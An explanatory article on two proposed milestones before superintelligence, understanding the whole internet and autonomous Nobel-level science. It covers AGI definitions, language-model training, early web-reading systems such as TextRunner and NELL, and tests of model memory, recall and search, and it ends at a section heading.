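# Two milestones before superintelligence: an AI that understands the whole internet and an AI that does Nobel-level science on its own

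## What counts as a milestone on the way to superintelligence?

In forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI), a milestone is a specific achievement, such as beating the world chess champion, that people can predict and later check. Forecasters use milestones to judge progress towards two larger and vaguer goals: human-level AI, which would match people across most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence, which would far exceed them in virtually all intellectual work. Researchers' proposed milestones include an AI that understands all the text on the internet and an AI that does Nobel-level research without human direction. An AI might reach either of these before it surpasses people at everything.

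### Human-level AI and superintelligence

Researchers often call human-level AI "artificial general intelligence", or AGI. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), the physicist Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 paper, and the AI researcher Shane Legg independently coined it in 2001. The term caught on without a settled meaning, and definitions differ on which people the machine has to match and what it has to match them at.

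In the position paper *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared nine definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI). One, from OpenAI's charter, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues objected that some intelligent activity has no clear price, and that law or custom might keep a machine from doing a job it is able to do. They proposed a series of performance levels instead. A "competent" AGI performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks, an "expert" AGI reaches the 90th percentile and an "exceptional" one the 99th. The highest level is superintelligence, which outperforms everybody.

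Other definitions set different standards. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, compares a system with a well-educated adult and gives it up to 10% for each of ten mental abilities. On that scale OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Muehlhauser, writing for the funder Open Philanthropy in 2016, suggested a machine that could do 95% of the occupations on the US government's list as well as the median person in the job, after at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the cost. The cost limit is so high in order to separate what a machine can do from whether anyone would pay for it.

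Definitions of superintelligence vary even more. An early one, in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), is an intellect that far outdoes the most gifted people in nearly every field, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. This excludes companies and the scientific community, which can do things no individual can but are not single intellects. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) instead compares superintelligence with such groups. It defines a superintelligence as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years, and does so perhaps ten times faster. The experts are limited to the technology of 2010, because otherwise they could in principle build a superintelligence and give it the problem.

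These differences are large enough to change a forecast. A system slightly better than the best living person at every intellectual task would reach the top level of Morris and colleagues' scale, but it could still fall well short of Genewein and colleagues' standard, because a research field can do much that its best member cannot.

A machine will not reach any of these milestones with all its abilities at once. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, because current models already are. Muehlhauser similarly argued a decade earlier that by the time a machine reaches human level at the last occupation on the list, it will probably be far beyond human level at many of the others. "Human-level AI" therefore arrives when the last ability on the forecaster's chosen list reaches human level.

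### How a language model works

Today's leading AI systems run on language models. A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text. The network is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers. The Chinese company DeepSeek gives figures for one such model, V4-Pro, in its technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

A model trains on a body of text called a corpus. V4-Pro trained on 33 trillion tokens. A token is the unit in which models process text and averages about three quarters of an English word, so that would be about 25 trillion words if all the text were English.

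The first and longest stage of training is pretraining, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next token. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token that might follow. The training program then computes a penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the token that did follow. The penalty is zero if *p* was 1 and grows as *p* shrinks. The program then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that together store what it has learned, to lower the penalty. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, though only 49 billion are used for any one token. It was trained on about twenty tokens of text per parameter, far too much for it to keep a complete copy. It still keeps a lot. Genewein and colleagues list memorising large parts of the internet among the abilities current systems have already shown.

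Pretraining produces a model that continues text, and post-training makes that model useful. DeepSeek, for example, first trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, using good examples and then reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. It then trained a single model to imitate them all. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation while a model is answering, and less from size alone.

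A model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, and new information reaches it through its context window, the amount of text it can process at one time. V4-Pro's window holds a million tokens, which is several books, or about one 33-millionth of what the model processed in training. Windows are hard to enlarge because, in the standard design, the model relates every token to every other. The computation this takes grows with the square of the length, so ten times the text takes a hundred times the computation. DeepSeek reached a million tokens by compressing the stored record of earlier text. Even so, no model can view the whole internet at once, so it relies on what its parameters retain from training and what it can find by searching.

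Searching is the work of an agent, a model that takes a series of actions to reach a goal. A surrounding program carries out each action, such as searching the web, running code or ordering a laboratory experiment. It then adds the result to the context window and runs the model again to get the next action. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, tools included, because that is what people use. They concede that this makes the same model look more or less intelligent depending on the software around it.

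### Why forecasters name earlier milestones

Forecasters cannot build a track record on a single event that has not happened yet. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) therefore recommend scoring forecasters on questions that can be settled within six to 24 months, and giving more weight to the long-range views of those who do well.

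Sarma and colleagues cite an experiment that shows how short-range questions can reveal forecasters' errors. Between 2021 and 2023, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI scores on several benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Scores on the mathematics benchmark MATH rose so fast that the actual result fell in the far upper tail of what forecasters had thought possible. By the second year, the machine learning researchers had improved their forecasts, but the "superforecasters", people with strong records on other subjects, still guessed too low. A question about AGI in 2050 could not have exposed either group's error in time to correct it. It is less certain that skill at short-range questions carries over to long-range ones, as Sarma and colleagues acknowledge.

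Governments and companies can also use milestones to decide when to reconsider their approach. Sarma and colleagues suggest doing so when an AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or when more than half of AI research is automated. They do not want policy to change automatically at these points. AI had already passed professional exams and exhausted benchmarks meant to last for years, but none of these events by itself changed policy much, partly because people disagreed about what each one meant.

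### What makes a milestone good

Some of that argument is avoidable. A forecast needs resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether the event has happened, and these have to specify both the achievement and the stage at which it counts. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the first existence of an ability, probably inside the company that built it, from its wide use and from its measurable effect on society. A forecaster who expects AGI in 2030 and an economist who expects no great effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. Even when the definition stays the same, the phrasing of the question can shift the median answer in expert surveys by 10 to 15 years.

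Money can also depend on the rules. Microsoft holds rights to OpenAI's technology that depend on when OpenAI reaches AGI. Under the October 2025 agreement, a panel of experts has to verify any claim that it has, Deni Ellis Béchard reported in Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. A panel can deal with cases that nobody foresaw, but it is a poor basis for a forecast because it leaves open how the experts will decide.

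A milestone with clear rules can still measure the wrong thing. The essay *Toward Better AI Milestones*, from the blog Second Thoughts, describes how people replace the question they care about with one that is easier to score. Chess is the standard example, because it seemed to require reasoning and anyone can see who won. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the champion Garry Kasparov by searching through enormous numbers of moves and rating the resulting positions with rules of thumb. Deep Blue could do nothing else, so the milestone was easy to verify but had almost no connection to general reasoning.

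In the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with an unseen person and an unseen machine and tries to tell which is which. Simple programs fooled unqualified judges as early as the 1960s, although the test looks hard to cheat. Morris and colleagues conclude that in practice it often shows how easy people are to fool. Béchard writes that when OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed the test decisively in 2025, it got little news coverage.

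One explanation for this history, which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued for, is that people redraw the border of "real intelligence" whenever a machine crosses it, to keep something for themselves. Another is that people learn from each success that the task required less than they had supposed. This second explanation is clearly right for chess, given how little else Deep Blue could do. It is less convincing for the Turing test, because the models that now pass can also write programs and answer doctoral-level science questions. Writing the criteria down beforehand is the best protection against both moving the border unfairly and misjudging what a task requires.

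A system can also meet the wording of a milestone without having the ability it was meant to test. A milestone of "the first book by an AI" would have been met in 1984, when a publisher released a volume of odd, disconnected prose by the simple program Racter. People bought it because a computer had written it. With language models, this usually happens through contamination, when test questions or answers appear in the training data. Burnell and colleagues therefore want test questions kept private and results audited by outsiders.

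Drawing milestones from real work helps, but such milestones can fail to show progress. *Toward Better AI Milestones* considers measuring the share of open requests on public software projects that an AI could complete. As AI improves, it clears the easy requests and leaves the hard ones, so the score stays near zero however good the AI becomes. The essay considers about ten candidates and finds only two that meet all its conditions: acing the Putnam (a university mathematics competition) and doing the laundry in a stranger's house.

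### The two milestones

The two milestones are understanding the knowledge people have already written down on the internet and producing new knowledge through Nobel-level research. Neither has an agreed official test.

The idea of a machine that understands the whole internet is older than today's language models. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, spoke of a search engine that would understand everything on the web. To "understand" might mean recalling a fact, explaining it, connecting it with a fact from a page in another language, or knowing which of two contradictory pages to believe. The scale of a modern corpus can make the goal look nearly accomplished, but a test of recall alone could repeat the mistake made with chess. Contamination is also unusually hard to avoid, because an AI trained on the whole internet has been trained on every test published there.

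An AI that does Nobel-level science on its own appeared as a milestone in a 2009 survey of AI experts and later became the aim of the Nobel Turing Challenge, which the systems biologist Hiroaki Kitano proposed in 2016. *Toward Better AI Milestones* includes new scientific discoveries among its candidates, but excludes results that journals accept only because an AI produced them and special-purpose programs that work in a single field. It also requires several results in different fields before any firm conclusion, since the first might be luck. These conditions concern the quality of the discovery. Autonomy, meaning how much of the project the AI did without human direction, from choosing the question to checking the answer, is harder to establish because a published result seldom records who thought of the question or how many failed attempts people discarded.

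## How did reading the whole web become a goal for AI?

Google co-founder Larry Page gave the goal its best-known wording in an October 2000 interview, available on the Academy of Achievement's *Larry Page* page. He called AI "the ultimate version of Google", a search engine that "would understand everything on the Web", know exactly what the user wanted and return the right thing. He reasoned that such an engine could answer almost any question, because almost everything is on the web, and that this would be AI. He said Google was "nowhere near" this but could get closer step by step. *Search Us, Says Google* (McGarvey, 2000) reports a similar remark from Page that autumn, when Google's index had passed a billion pages. Google ranked those pages largely by the links between them, which doesn't require understanding what a page is about.

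In May 2002 Page told an audience at Stanford that Google would fulfil its mission only when its search engine was "AI-complete", according to O'Reilly's *Google Speaks*. Programmers use this term for a problem that nobody could solve without first building a human-level intelligence, according to the Jargon File's *AI-complete* entry. Its examples are seeing and understanding language as well as a human does. The term imitates "NP-complete", from the theory of computation. Mathematicians have proved that a fast method for any one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in a very large class. Nobody has proved anything comparable about AI-complete problems, but people who use the term suspect, after decades of failed attempts, that certain tasks need all of intelligence at once.

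Page argued in Stanford eCorner's *Envisioning the Future for Google* (2002) that a perfect search engine could answer any question, "which means you can do basically anything". If he is right, understanding the web would arrive together with human-level AI, so it could not be a milestone on the way there. But many questions have no answer on the web, and a system that can explain how to mend a pipe can't necessarily mend it. AI researchers also used to consider translation AI-complete, meaning that it would require human-level AI, but language models now translate well without matching people at everything.

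### Growing a list of books from five examples

Page and Brin had already tried a modest kind of web reading while Google was still a Stanford project. In *What can you do with a Web in your Pocket?*, Brin, Motwani and colleagues (1998) set out to compile a list of books and their authors from ordinary web pages. They started with five books, including Isaac Asimov's *The Robots of Dawn* and David Brin's *Startide Rising*.

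The program first searched its stored pages for places where one of the five titles appeared close to its author's name, and found 199 such places. It then compared the text around them and derived three patterns. One, from a science fiction site, was a list entry with the title, the word "by", the author's name and an opening bracket. Anything else on that site in the same format was probably a book too. The three patterns produced 4,047 pairs of authors and titles. The program looked for those books on other pages, derived more patterns from what it found, and used them to find more books. After three rounds it had 15,257 books. About 95% of a random sample were real books, and roughly a quarter of the sample were real books missing from Amazon and several other large sites.

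The method works because many web pages repeat the same information. A program that misses 99 mentions of a book can still find the hundredth, so it can skip any sentence it cannot handle. The method's weakness appeared in the second round, when the program listed "Conclusion" as the author of 242 genuine titles. The researchers deleted these entries by hand. Otherwise, the program would have searched in the next round for pages with the word "Conclusion" near those titles and might have learned new patterns from them.

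### Machine reading

The Stanford program collected one kind of fact, which its designers had chosen. In 2006 Oren Etzioni, Michele Banko and Michael Cafarella of the University of Washington urged AI researchers to aim for "machine reading", the automatic understanding of text without human supervision. This ambition was partly old. *Learning by Reading* (Barker et al.) describes a traditional goal of AI as a system that reads texts on a topic, builds a model of the topic and reasons with it. The web added scale, which gave researchers a reason to automate the process. In later slides Etzioni argued that AI needs a massive amount of knowledge and has to acquire it automatically. The alternatives he listed were Cyc, a long-running project whose staff wrote down common-sense facts by hand, and schemes that gathered facts from volunteers or through games.

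The US military's research agency, DARPA, started its Machine Reading Program in 2009 to turn ordinary text into knowledge that reasoning software could use. Etzioni's slides mention the program alongside IBM's Watson, which beat human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011.

The Washington group's best-known system was TextRunner. Banko, Cafarella and colleagues explain in *Open Information Extraction from the Web* that before it, someone had to name each relation to look for, such as "is the capital of", and then write rules or label examples for it, so the work grew in proportion to the number of relations. TextRunner instead went through its corpus once and extracted whatever relations the sentences expressed. From "kale contains calcium" it would take the triple (kale, contains, calcium). This works because English expresses most relations in a few standard ways, often with a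 verb between two noun phrases. TextRunner used simple rules of thumb to label its training examples, so people did not have to.

TextRunner often cut its phrases in the wrong place. From "Faust made a deal with the devil", a system of this kind might extract (Faust, made, a deal), which omits who the deal was with. The group's 2011 successor, ReVerb, accepted a relation phrase only if it began with a verb and matched one of a few grammatical patterns, so it took "made a deal with" as the relation and "the devil" as its object. ReVerb also discarded relation phrases so specific that they occurred with very few different pairs of nouns.

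### NELL and the spread of errors

Carnegie Mellon University's Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL) began running in January 2010, and its designers intended it to run forever. Each day it had to extract more facts from the web and become better at extracting them. *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues, 2010) describes the first version, which DARPA, Google and Yahoo helped fund. It started with 123 categories, such as cities and birds, and 55 relations, such as which company makes which product. The team supplied 10 to 15 examples of each category and relation, along with 2 billion sentences from English web pages.

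NELL used the same cycle of examples and patterns as the Stanford book project, so it faced the same danger. Mitchell, in *Never Ending Language Learning*, illustrates it with a program that is learning which words name cities:

1. The program starts with Paris, Pittsburgh, Seattle and Montpelier.
2. It finds that these names often follow "mayor of" and "live in", and adopts both patterns.
3. The patterns lead it to San Francisco and Berlin. But people also write "live in denial", so "denial" joins the list of cities.
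4. The program now looks for text that surrounds its new cities. "Denial" often follows "traits such as", and that pattern brings in "anxiety" and "selfishness".

Researchers call this semantic drift. NELL limited it mainly by learning all its categories together. The designers specified which categories could not overlap, so if NELL had already classed "denial" as an emotion, it could not also accept it as a city. Words from one category also served as counterexamples for another, which helped eliminate loose patterns such as "live in". NELL also checked that both items in a relation were of the right type, so only an athlete could play for a team.

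NELL also combined four methods. One used patterns in sentences, another used lists and tables, and a third used the form of the words, since a phrase ending in "peak" probably names a mountain. The fourth inferred new facts from old ones using rules a person had approved, such as "an athlete in the NBA plays basketball". NELL accepted a candidate if several methods proposed it, or if one method gave it a probability above 0.9. For sentence patterns the probability was 1 − 0.5ᶜ, where *c* is the number of accepted patterns that had found the candidate. Three patterns give 0.875 and four give about 0.94, so a candidate found by sentence patterns needed either four of them or support from another method.

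Agreement between methods is strong evidence only if they make different mistakes. Two methods that each err one time in ten will both be wrong one time in a hundred if their errors are independent. The errors of NELL's methods were not entirely independent. NELL had classified "cookies" as a baked good, and on the web it found the phrase "cookies are enabled in", where cookies are the small files that websites store in a browser. It then used "are enabled in" as a pattern for finding baked goods, which led it to "persistent cookies". The method that examined the form of words supported the same classification because the phrase ended in "cookies", so NELL added "persistent cookies" to its baked goods.

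After 67 days, NELL had 242,453 facts, with an estimated accuracy of 74%. About 95% of them only assigned something to a category, for example that the buff-throated warbler is a bird. Human judges checked 100 facts from each third of the run, and the last column below is an estimate for all the facts from that period, based on the error rate in the sample.

| Cycles | Facts added | Estimated accuracy | Implied number of wrong facts |
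|---|---|---|---|
| 1–22 | 88,502 | 90% | about 9,000 |
| 23–44 | 77,835 | 71% | about 23,000 |
| 45–66 | 76,116 | 57% | about 33,000 |

Each estimate came from a sample of 100, so it could be off by up to about ten percentage points, much too little to explain a fall from 90% to 57%. Carlson and colleagues say accuracy fell because NELL learned the easiest facts first and because its mistakes led it to make more. This version of NELL also never removed a fact it had accepted. Accuracy varied widely by subject. All the sampled facts about chief executives were right, while accuracy for card games fell from 40% to zero as NELL took in casino spam.

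Later versions of NELL could delete facts and take corrections from the public, and NELL's reading improved between 2010 and 2016 in the team's tests. Mitchell puts the eventual total at about 120 million "beliefs", which includes all candidate facts, however doubtful. NELL assigned high confidence to only about 3% of them.

Mitchell also identifies a deeper problem. A program that learns from its own output can measure whether its conclusions agree with each other, but not whether they are true. His group found a partial way round this. If two methods answer the same yes-or-no question with error rates *e*₁ and *e*₂, and their errors are independent, they agree, by both being right or both being wrong, at the rate 1 − *e*₁ − *e*₂ + 2*e*₁*e*₂. Three methods give three such equations with three unknowns, which are enough to work out the error rates from how often the methods agree, without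 checking any answers. For example, if each pair agrees 82% of the time and all are better than chance, each must be wrong 10% of the time. Shared errors like the one about cookies make this calculation wrong, so the group replaced strict independence with the weaker assumption that more independent errors are more likely.

### Requirements for a web-scale reader

In 2010 the Washington researchers wrote down what a full solution would need. Poon, Christensen and colleagues, in *Machine Reading at the University of Washington*, list five requirements:

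- **End-to-end:** the system takes in raw text, extracts knowledge and uses it to answer questions or support other tasks.
- **High quality:** it extracts knowledge accurately.
- **Large-scale:** it works on the whole web and is open to any subject, genre and language.
- **Maximally autonomous:** it needs as little human effort as possible.
- **Continuous learning:** it keeps adding new texts, and improves through users' questions and feedback.

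This is a useful description of the milestone but a poor test for it, because it doesn't specify the required accuracy or a set of questions to answer. NELL read only English, and its designers had to supply the initial categories. TextRunner could extract billions of facts, but only shallow ones from simple sentences. Poon and colleagues report that two of the group's more thorough systems answered more questions about biomedical papers correctly than TextRunner did. USP gave more than three times as many correct answers, and LOFT more than six times as many, but both were much harder to run on large amounts of text.

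### Why stored facts fell short of understanding

Web extraction depended on repetition, which also limited it. Poon and colleagues point out that the web states a small number of facts very often and a huge number rarely. A program can easily extract a fact that appears on a thousand pages, and the result is unlikely to be an extraction error. To extract a fact that appears only once, the program has to understand the sentence. Counting mentions is also a bad way to judge truth, because a popular myth may appear on more pages than its correction.

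Many facts do not appear in any sentence at all. Poon and colleagues' example is that kale prevents osteoporosis, which a reader could infer from two statements: kale contains calcium, and calcium helps to prevent osteoporosis. A system that only stores sentences as triples has both premises and no conclusion. Even the inference needs care, because whether kale helps depends on how much calcium it supplies and how much of that the body absorbs, and neither triple contains this information. (Researchers have also combined papers in this way to look for new discoveries.)

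*We KnowItAll*, a set of slides on the Washington group's work, describes the output of such systems as isolated "nuggets". Before a program can connect them, it has to work out which ones are about the same thing. If X and M were both born in 1941, are citizens of the same country and have the same friends, they may be one person under two names. It is just as common for one word to refer to different things, such as "coach", which can mean a person or a vehicle.

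Triples also discard much of what a sentence means. NELL had no way to represent when a fact was true, so the judges in 2010 counted a team's former coach as a correct answer. A bare triple also has no place for qualifiers such as "in mice", "according to the defendant" or "unless the dose is too high". Someone who understands an article can follow its argument and notice where it fails, and even an accurate list of the things it mentions isn't enough for that.

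### The move to language models

A language model avoids most of these design choices because pretraining needs only text, so nobody has to choose categories or supply seed facts. Qualifications such as "in mice" remain in that text and affect what the model learns to predict. The NELL team also moved in this direction. They added a component that represented words as learned lists of numbers, and suggested that deep networks might eventually replace NELL's fixed categories and relations.

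Page had expected something similar. In remarks to the American Association for the Advancement of Science, reproduced in *Google Speaks*, he predicted that AI would take a lot of computation and not many clever algorithms. His reason was that human DNA, the "programming" for a person, compresses to about 600 megabytes, less than an operating system. The argument is weak, since a newborn has all that DNA and still has years of learning ahead, but the prediction about computation was largely right.

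Language models meet some of the 2010 requirements far better than NELL or TextRunner did. They take in raw text on any subject and answer questions about it directly. They do worse on continuous learning, because their parameters normally stay fixed after training. Their knowledge is also spread across those parameters, so a fact has no separate entry to inspect or remove. NELL, by contrast, recorded the source of every fact, and its later versions could delete a wrong one.

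In December 2025, *In 2000 Larry Page said Google was 'nowhere near' the ultimate search* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) suggested that Google's Gemini might be close to what Page had described. The evidence was Gemini's benchmark results, its million-token context window and its ability to work with images, audio and video. A model could have all of these and still misunderstand much of the web.

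## Have language models read and understood the internet?

Developers have trained language models on more text than a person could read in thousands of lifetimes, but this is probably less than half of all public text. A model retains only a small part of its training text, and how well it understands that part depends on the test.

### How much text goes into training

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their corpora, so the best figures come from models that anyone can download. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) gives the first four corpus sizes below, and the last is for the DeepSeek model described earlier. The right-hand column shows how long a person would need to read each corpus at 250 words a minute without stopping.

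| Model | Released | Training tokens | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 2023 | 0.3 trillion | 1,700 years |
| Llama 2 | 2023 | 1.8 trillion | 10,000 years |
| Llama 3 | 2024 | 15.6 trillion | 89,000 years |
| Qwen2.5 | 2024 | 18 trillion | 103,000 years |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 trillion | 188,000 years |

Reading about 15 trillion tokens, or 11 trillion words, without stopping would take a person roughly 86,000 years. Someone who read eight hours a day for 60 years would get through about 2.6 billion words, and V4-Pro's corpus would take more than 9,000 such lifetimes to read.

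More text is available than even the largest models use. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reports that these models use tens of trillions of words, while the biggest public datasets are about ten times that size. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, holds hundreds of trillions of words before filtering. Much of this is spam, navigation menus and copies of other pages, so developers would not want to train on all of it.

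*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) estimated how much public text people have written and when training sets would grow to match it. If trends continued, this would happen between 2026 and 2032. It could happen slightly earlier if developers "overtrained" their models, which means training smaller models on more text to make them cheaper to run. In 2024 Epoch AI put the usable stock at about 300 trillion tokens, within a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. V4-Pro's corpus would be about 11% of the central estimate, and between 3% and 33% across the range.

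Published corpora are therefore still smaller than the stock of text, and they have grown more slowly than the earlier trend, which Epoch AI measured at 3.7 times a year. At that rate, Llama 3's 15.6 trillion tokens in 2024 would have grown to more than 200 trillion by 2026, over six times what DeepSeek used. Closed models may have larger corpora, but nobody outside the companies can check.

A training corpus may also contain a lot of text from outside the internet, so its token count can overstate how much of the web a model has read. The American start-up Arcee AI trained its Trinity-Large model on more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text, which other models had generated, according to The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital*.

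Private emails, company files and medical records are mostly absent from training data, as are many pages behind a login or a paywall. Most video is missing too, and a transcript preserves only what people said. Developers' filters remove some good pages along with the junk, and a model's parameters contain nothing published after its training cutoff. Multilingual text made up only about 8% of Llama 3's corpus, against 17% for computer code and 25% for mathematics and reasoning, so the model was trained on far less of the web in most other languages than in English.

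### How much a model can store

It is hard to measure a model's memory because memory and skill can produce the same answer. A model that completes "17 + 25 =" correctly may have seen that sum in training, or it may be able to add. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, avoided this problem by training models on random data. (This is a different Morris from the one who proposed levels of AGI.) Random data has no patterns to learn, so a model can predict it better than chance only by memorising it.

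The researchers trained hundreds of models, with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion parameters, on datasets of increasing size. The amount each model memorised rose with the size of the dataset and then levelled off. The limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. This is enough to work out roughly how much of its corpus a large model could hold word for word:

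1. A trillion parameters at 3.6 bits each can store 3.6 trillion bits, or 450 gigabytes.
2. A token averages about four characters, and plain text normally takes 8 bits per character, so each token takes 32 bits. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens is then 480 trillion bits, or 60 terabytes.
3. Dividing 3.6 by 480 gives 0.75%.

So the model could keep less than 1% of the corpus as plain text, and only if it stored nothing else. Business Standard's *China's Moonshot launches world's largest open AI model, nears US rivals* reports that a larger model, Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. On the same assumptions, it could still hold only about 2% of a corpus of that size.

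The 3.6 figure comes from models several hundred times smaller than the one in the example, and other measurements are lower. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of about 2 bits per parameter, which Allen-Zhu and Li obtained by training models on invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gives a figure of about 0.8 bits, from a test in which models had to memorise random labels. These figures reduce the share to about 0.4% and 0.2%, respectively. With any of the three figures, the model has to discard nearly all the wording of its corpus.

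A model can instead compress its training text by learning the patterns in it. A model that has learned French spelling does not need a separate record of every French sentence, just as a child who has learned to add does not need to remember each sum. Morris and colleagues saw signs of this in models trained on ordinary text. The models memorised their examples until they reached capacity. After that, they memorised less about each example and began to do better on text they had not seen, a kind of shift researchers call "grokking".

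Isolated facts do not compress in the same way. Nobody can work out a minor poet's date of birth from general principles, so a model has to store it. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* tests how many obscure facts models can recall in order to estimate their size when their makers keep it secret. It also cites an estimate that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorise all the facts in Wikidata, the free database that accompanies Wikipedia, even after seeing each one 100 times. Wikidata is a tiny part of the internet, and most facts on the web do not appear 100 times.

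### Perplexity

The usual measure of how well a model has learned to predict text is perplexity. It comes directly from the penalty used in pretraining. For a text of *N* tokens, where *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came in position *i*, the formula is:

perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *pᵢ* )

Perplexity is the average penalty per token, converted from a logarithm back into an ordinary number. Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4. The perplexity is the inverse, 4, which means the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1.

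Perplexity also determines how far a model can compress text. A program can use the model's predictions to give likely tokens short codes and unlikely tokens long ones. The average code length in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the perplexity, so a model with a perplexity of 8 needs 3 bits per token instead of 32. The 15-trillion-token corpus would shrink from 60 terabytes to between 5 and 6. The trillion-parameter model's 450 gigabytes could hold only 8% of the compressed corpus.

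Perplexity is a flawed measure of understanding because it counts every token equally. The word "not" may reverse the conclusion of a medical article, but giving it a low probability raises a model's perplexity no more than giving the same probability to an author's middle name. Perplexity also mixes memory with skill, since a model can lower it either by memorising common legal notices or by following an argument. And perplexities are not directly comparable between models that divide text into tokens differently. For these reasons, researchers mostly test understanding by asking models questions.

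### Recall of rare facts

SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, consists of 4,326 short factual questions, each with a single answer that is easy to check. Its writers chose questions that OpenAI's own models often got wrong. Researchers at Google later produced a cleaner set of 1,000 questions, SimpleQA Verified. Without a search tool, a model can answer the questions only from its parameters.

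Google reported a score of 72% for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. That is impressive on questions picked for their difficulty, but one of the strongest models of its time still failed on more than a quarter of them. The leading open model in 2026 was V4-Pro, which *DeepSeek-V4* puts 20 percentage points ahead of every earlier open model. DeepSeek also found a large gap between V4-Pro and the smaller V4-Flash. Its explanation, which fits the storage measurements, is that a model with more parameters retains more from pretraining.

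### Joining facts from different documents

In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues described a failure they called the "reversal curse". They trained models on invented facts stated in one order, such as a fictional composer's name followed by the title of his work. The models did no better than chance when asked who had composed the work. The same pattern appeared with real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but often failed to name Tom Cruise as her son.

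The problem arises because a model learns in pretraining to predict later tokens from earlier ones, so training on a sentence that runs from Cruise to Pfeiffer does little to help it get from Pfeiffer to Cruise. In 2024 researchers at Meta largely removed the problem in their tests by also training on text with the word order reversed. It is simpler to put the sentence in the model's context window, where it has no difficulty, or to let the model reason before answering, so that it can list likely candidates and check each in the direction it knows. The Cruise question no longer works as a test because so many web pages now discuss it. The reversal curse was evidence that a model could store a sentence without fully grasping the fact, but it is weak evidence about what a current model with a search tool can do.

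A harder test is whether a model can draw a conclusion that no single document contains. In 2024 Johannes Treutlein, Dami Choi and colleagues trained models on statements giving the distances between known cities and one unnamed city, which appeared only as a code number. The trained model could say that the city was Paris and answer questions about it, such as what people eat there. It had combined information from many separate training examples. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and on more complicated problems.

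FRAMES, published by Google researchers the same year, tests the more practical version of this skill. It has 824 questions, each requiring facts from two to 15 Wikipedia articles. Google's best model at the time got 40% right from memory and 66% when it could look up articles in several steps. By late 2025, the best reported scores for models with search were around 87%. Models now routinely make the kind of connection that was missing from TextRunner's stored triples, and they do it best when they are given the facts.

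### Using long documents

A large context window is useful only if the model can use what is in it. The standard check is the "needle in a haystack" test, in which researchers insert an unrelated sentence into a long text and ask the model about it, varying the text's length and the sentence's position. The Decoder reports that Trinity-Large scored 0.976 out of 1 on texts of 512,000 tokens, twice as long as those Arcee had trained it on. Several other models accept a million tokens.

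This is a near-perfect score on a rather easy test. The question usually shares words with the hidden sentence, so the model can find the sentence by matching them. In 2025 Ali Modarressi and colleagues introduced a test called NoLiMa that removes this overlap. The hidden sentence might mention that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question would be which character has been to Dresden. To answer, the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 99% on very short texts and 70% at 32,000 tokens, and most of the other models did much worse. Newer models are better at long texts, but the result is still a good reason not to treat the size of a window as a measure of how much a model can understand at once.

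### Finding obscure information

For most practical purposes, a fact that a model can find within a minute is nearly as useful as one it remembers. OpenAI's BrowseComp, released in April 2025, uses 1,266 questions to test how well models can find facts online. For each question, the writers started with an obscure fact and described it through several vague clues. The answer is easy to check, but a simple search will not find it. People who tried the questions with a search engine gave up on about 70% of them after two hours. OpenAI's research agent scored 51.5% when the test came out, and by early 2026 the leading agents scored above 80%.

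AI is well ahead of ordinary human searchers on this test. But the test is artificial in one way, because somebody already knows each answer and has planted the clues that lead to it, while a real researcher does not know whether the answer exists.

### The author of an 1808 sketchbook

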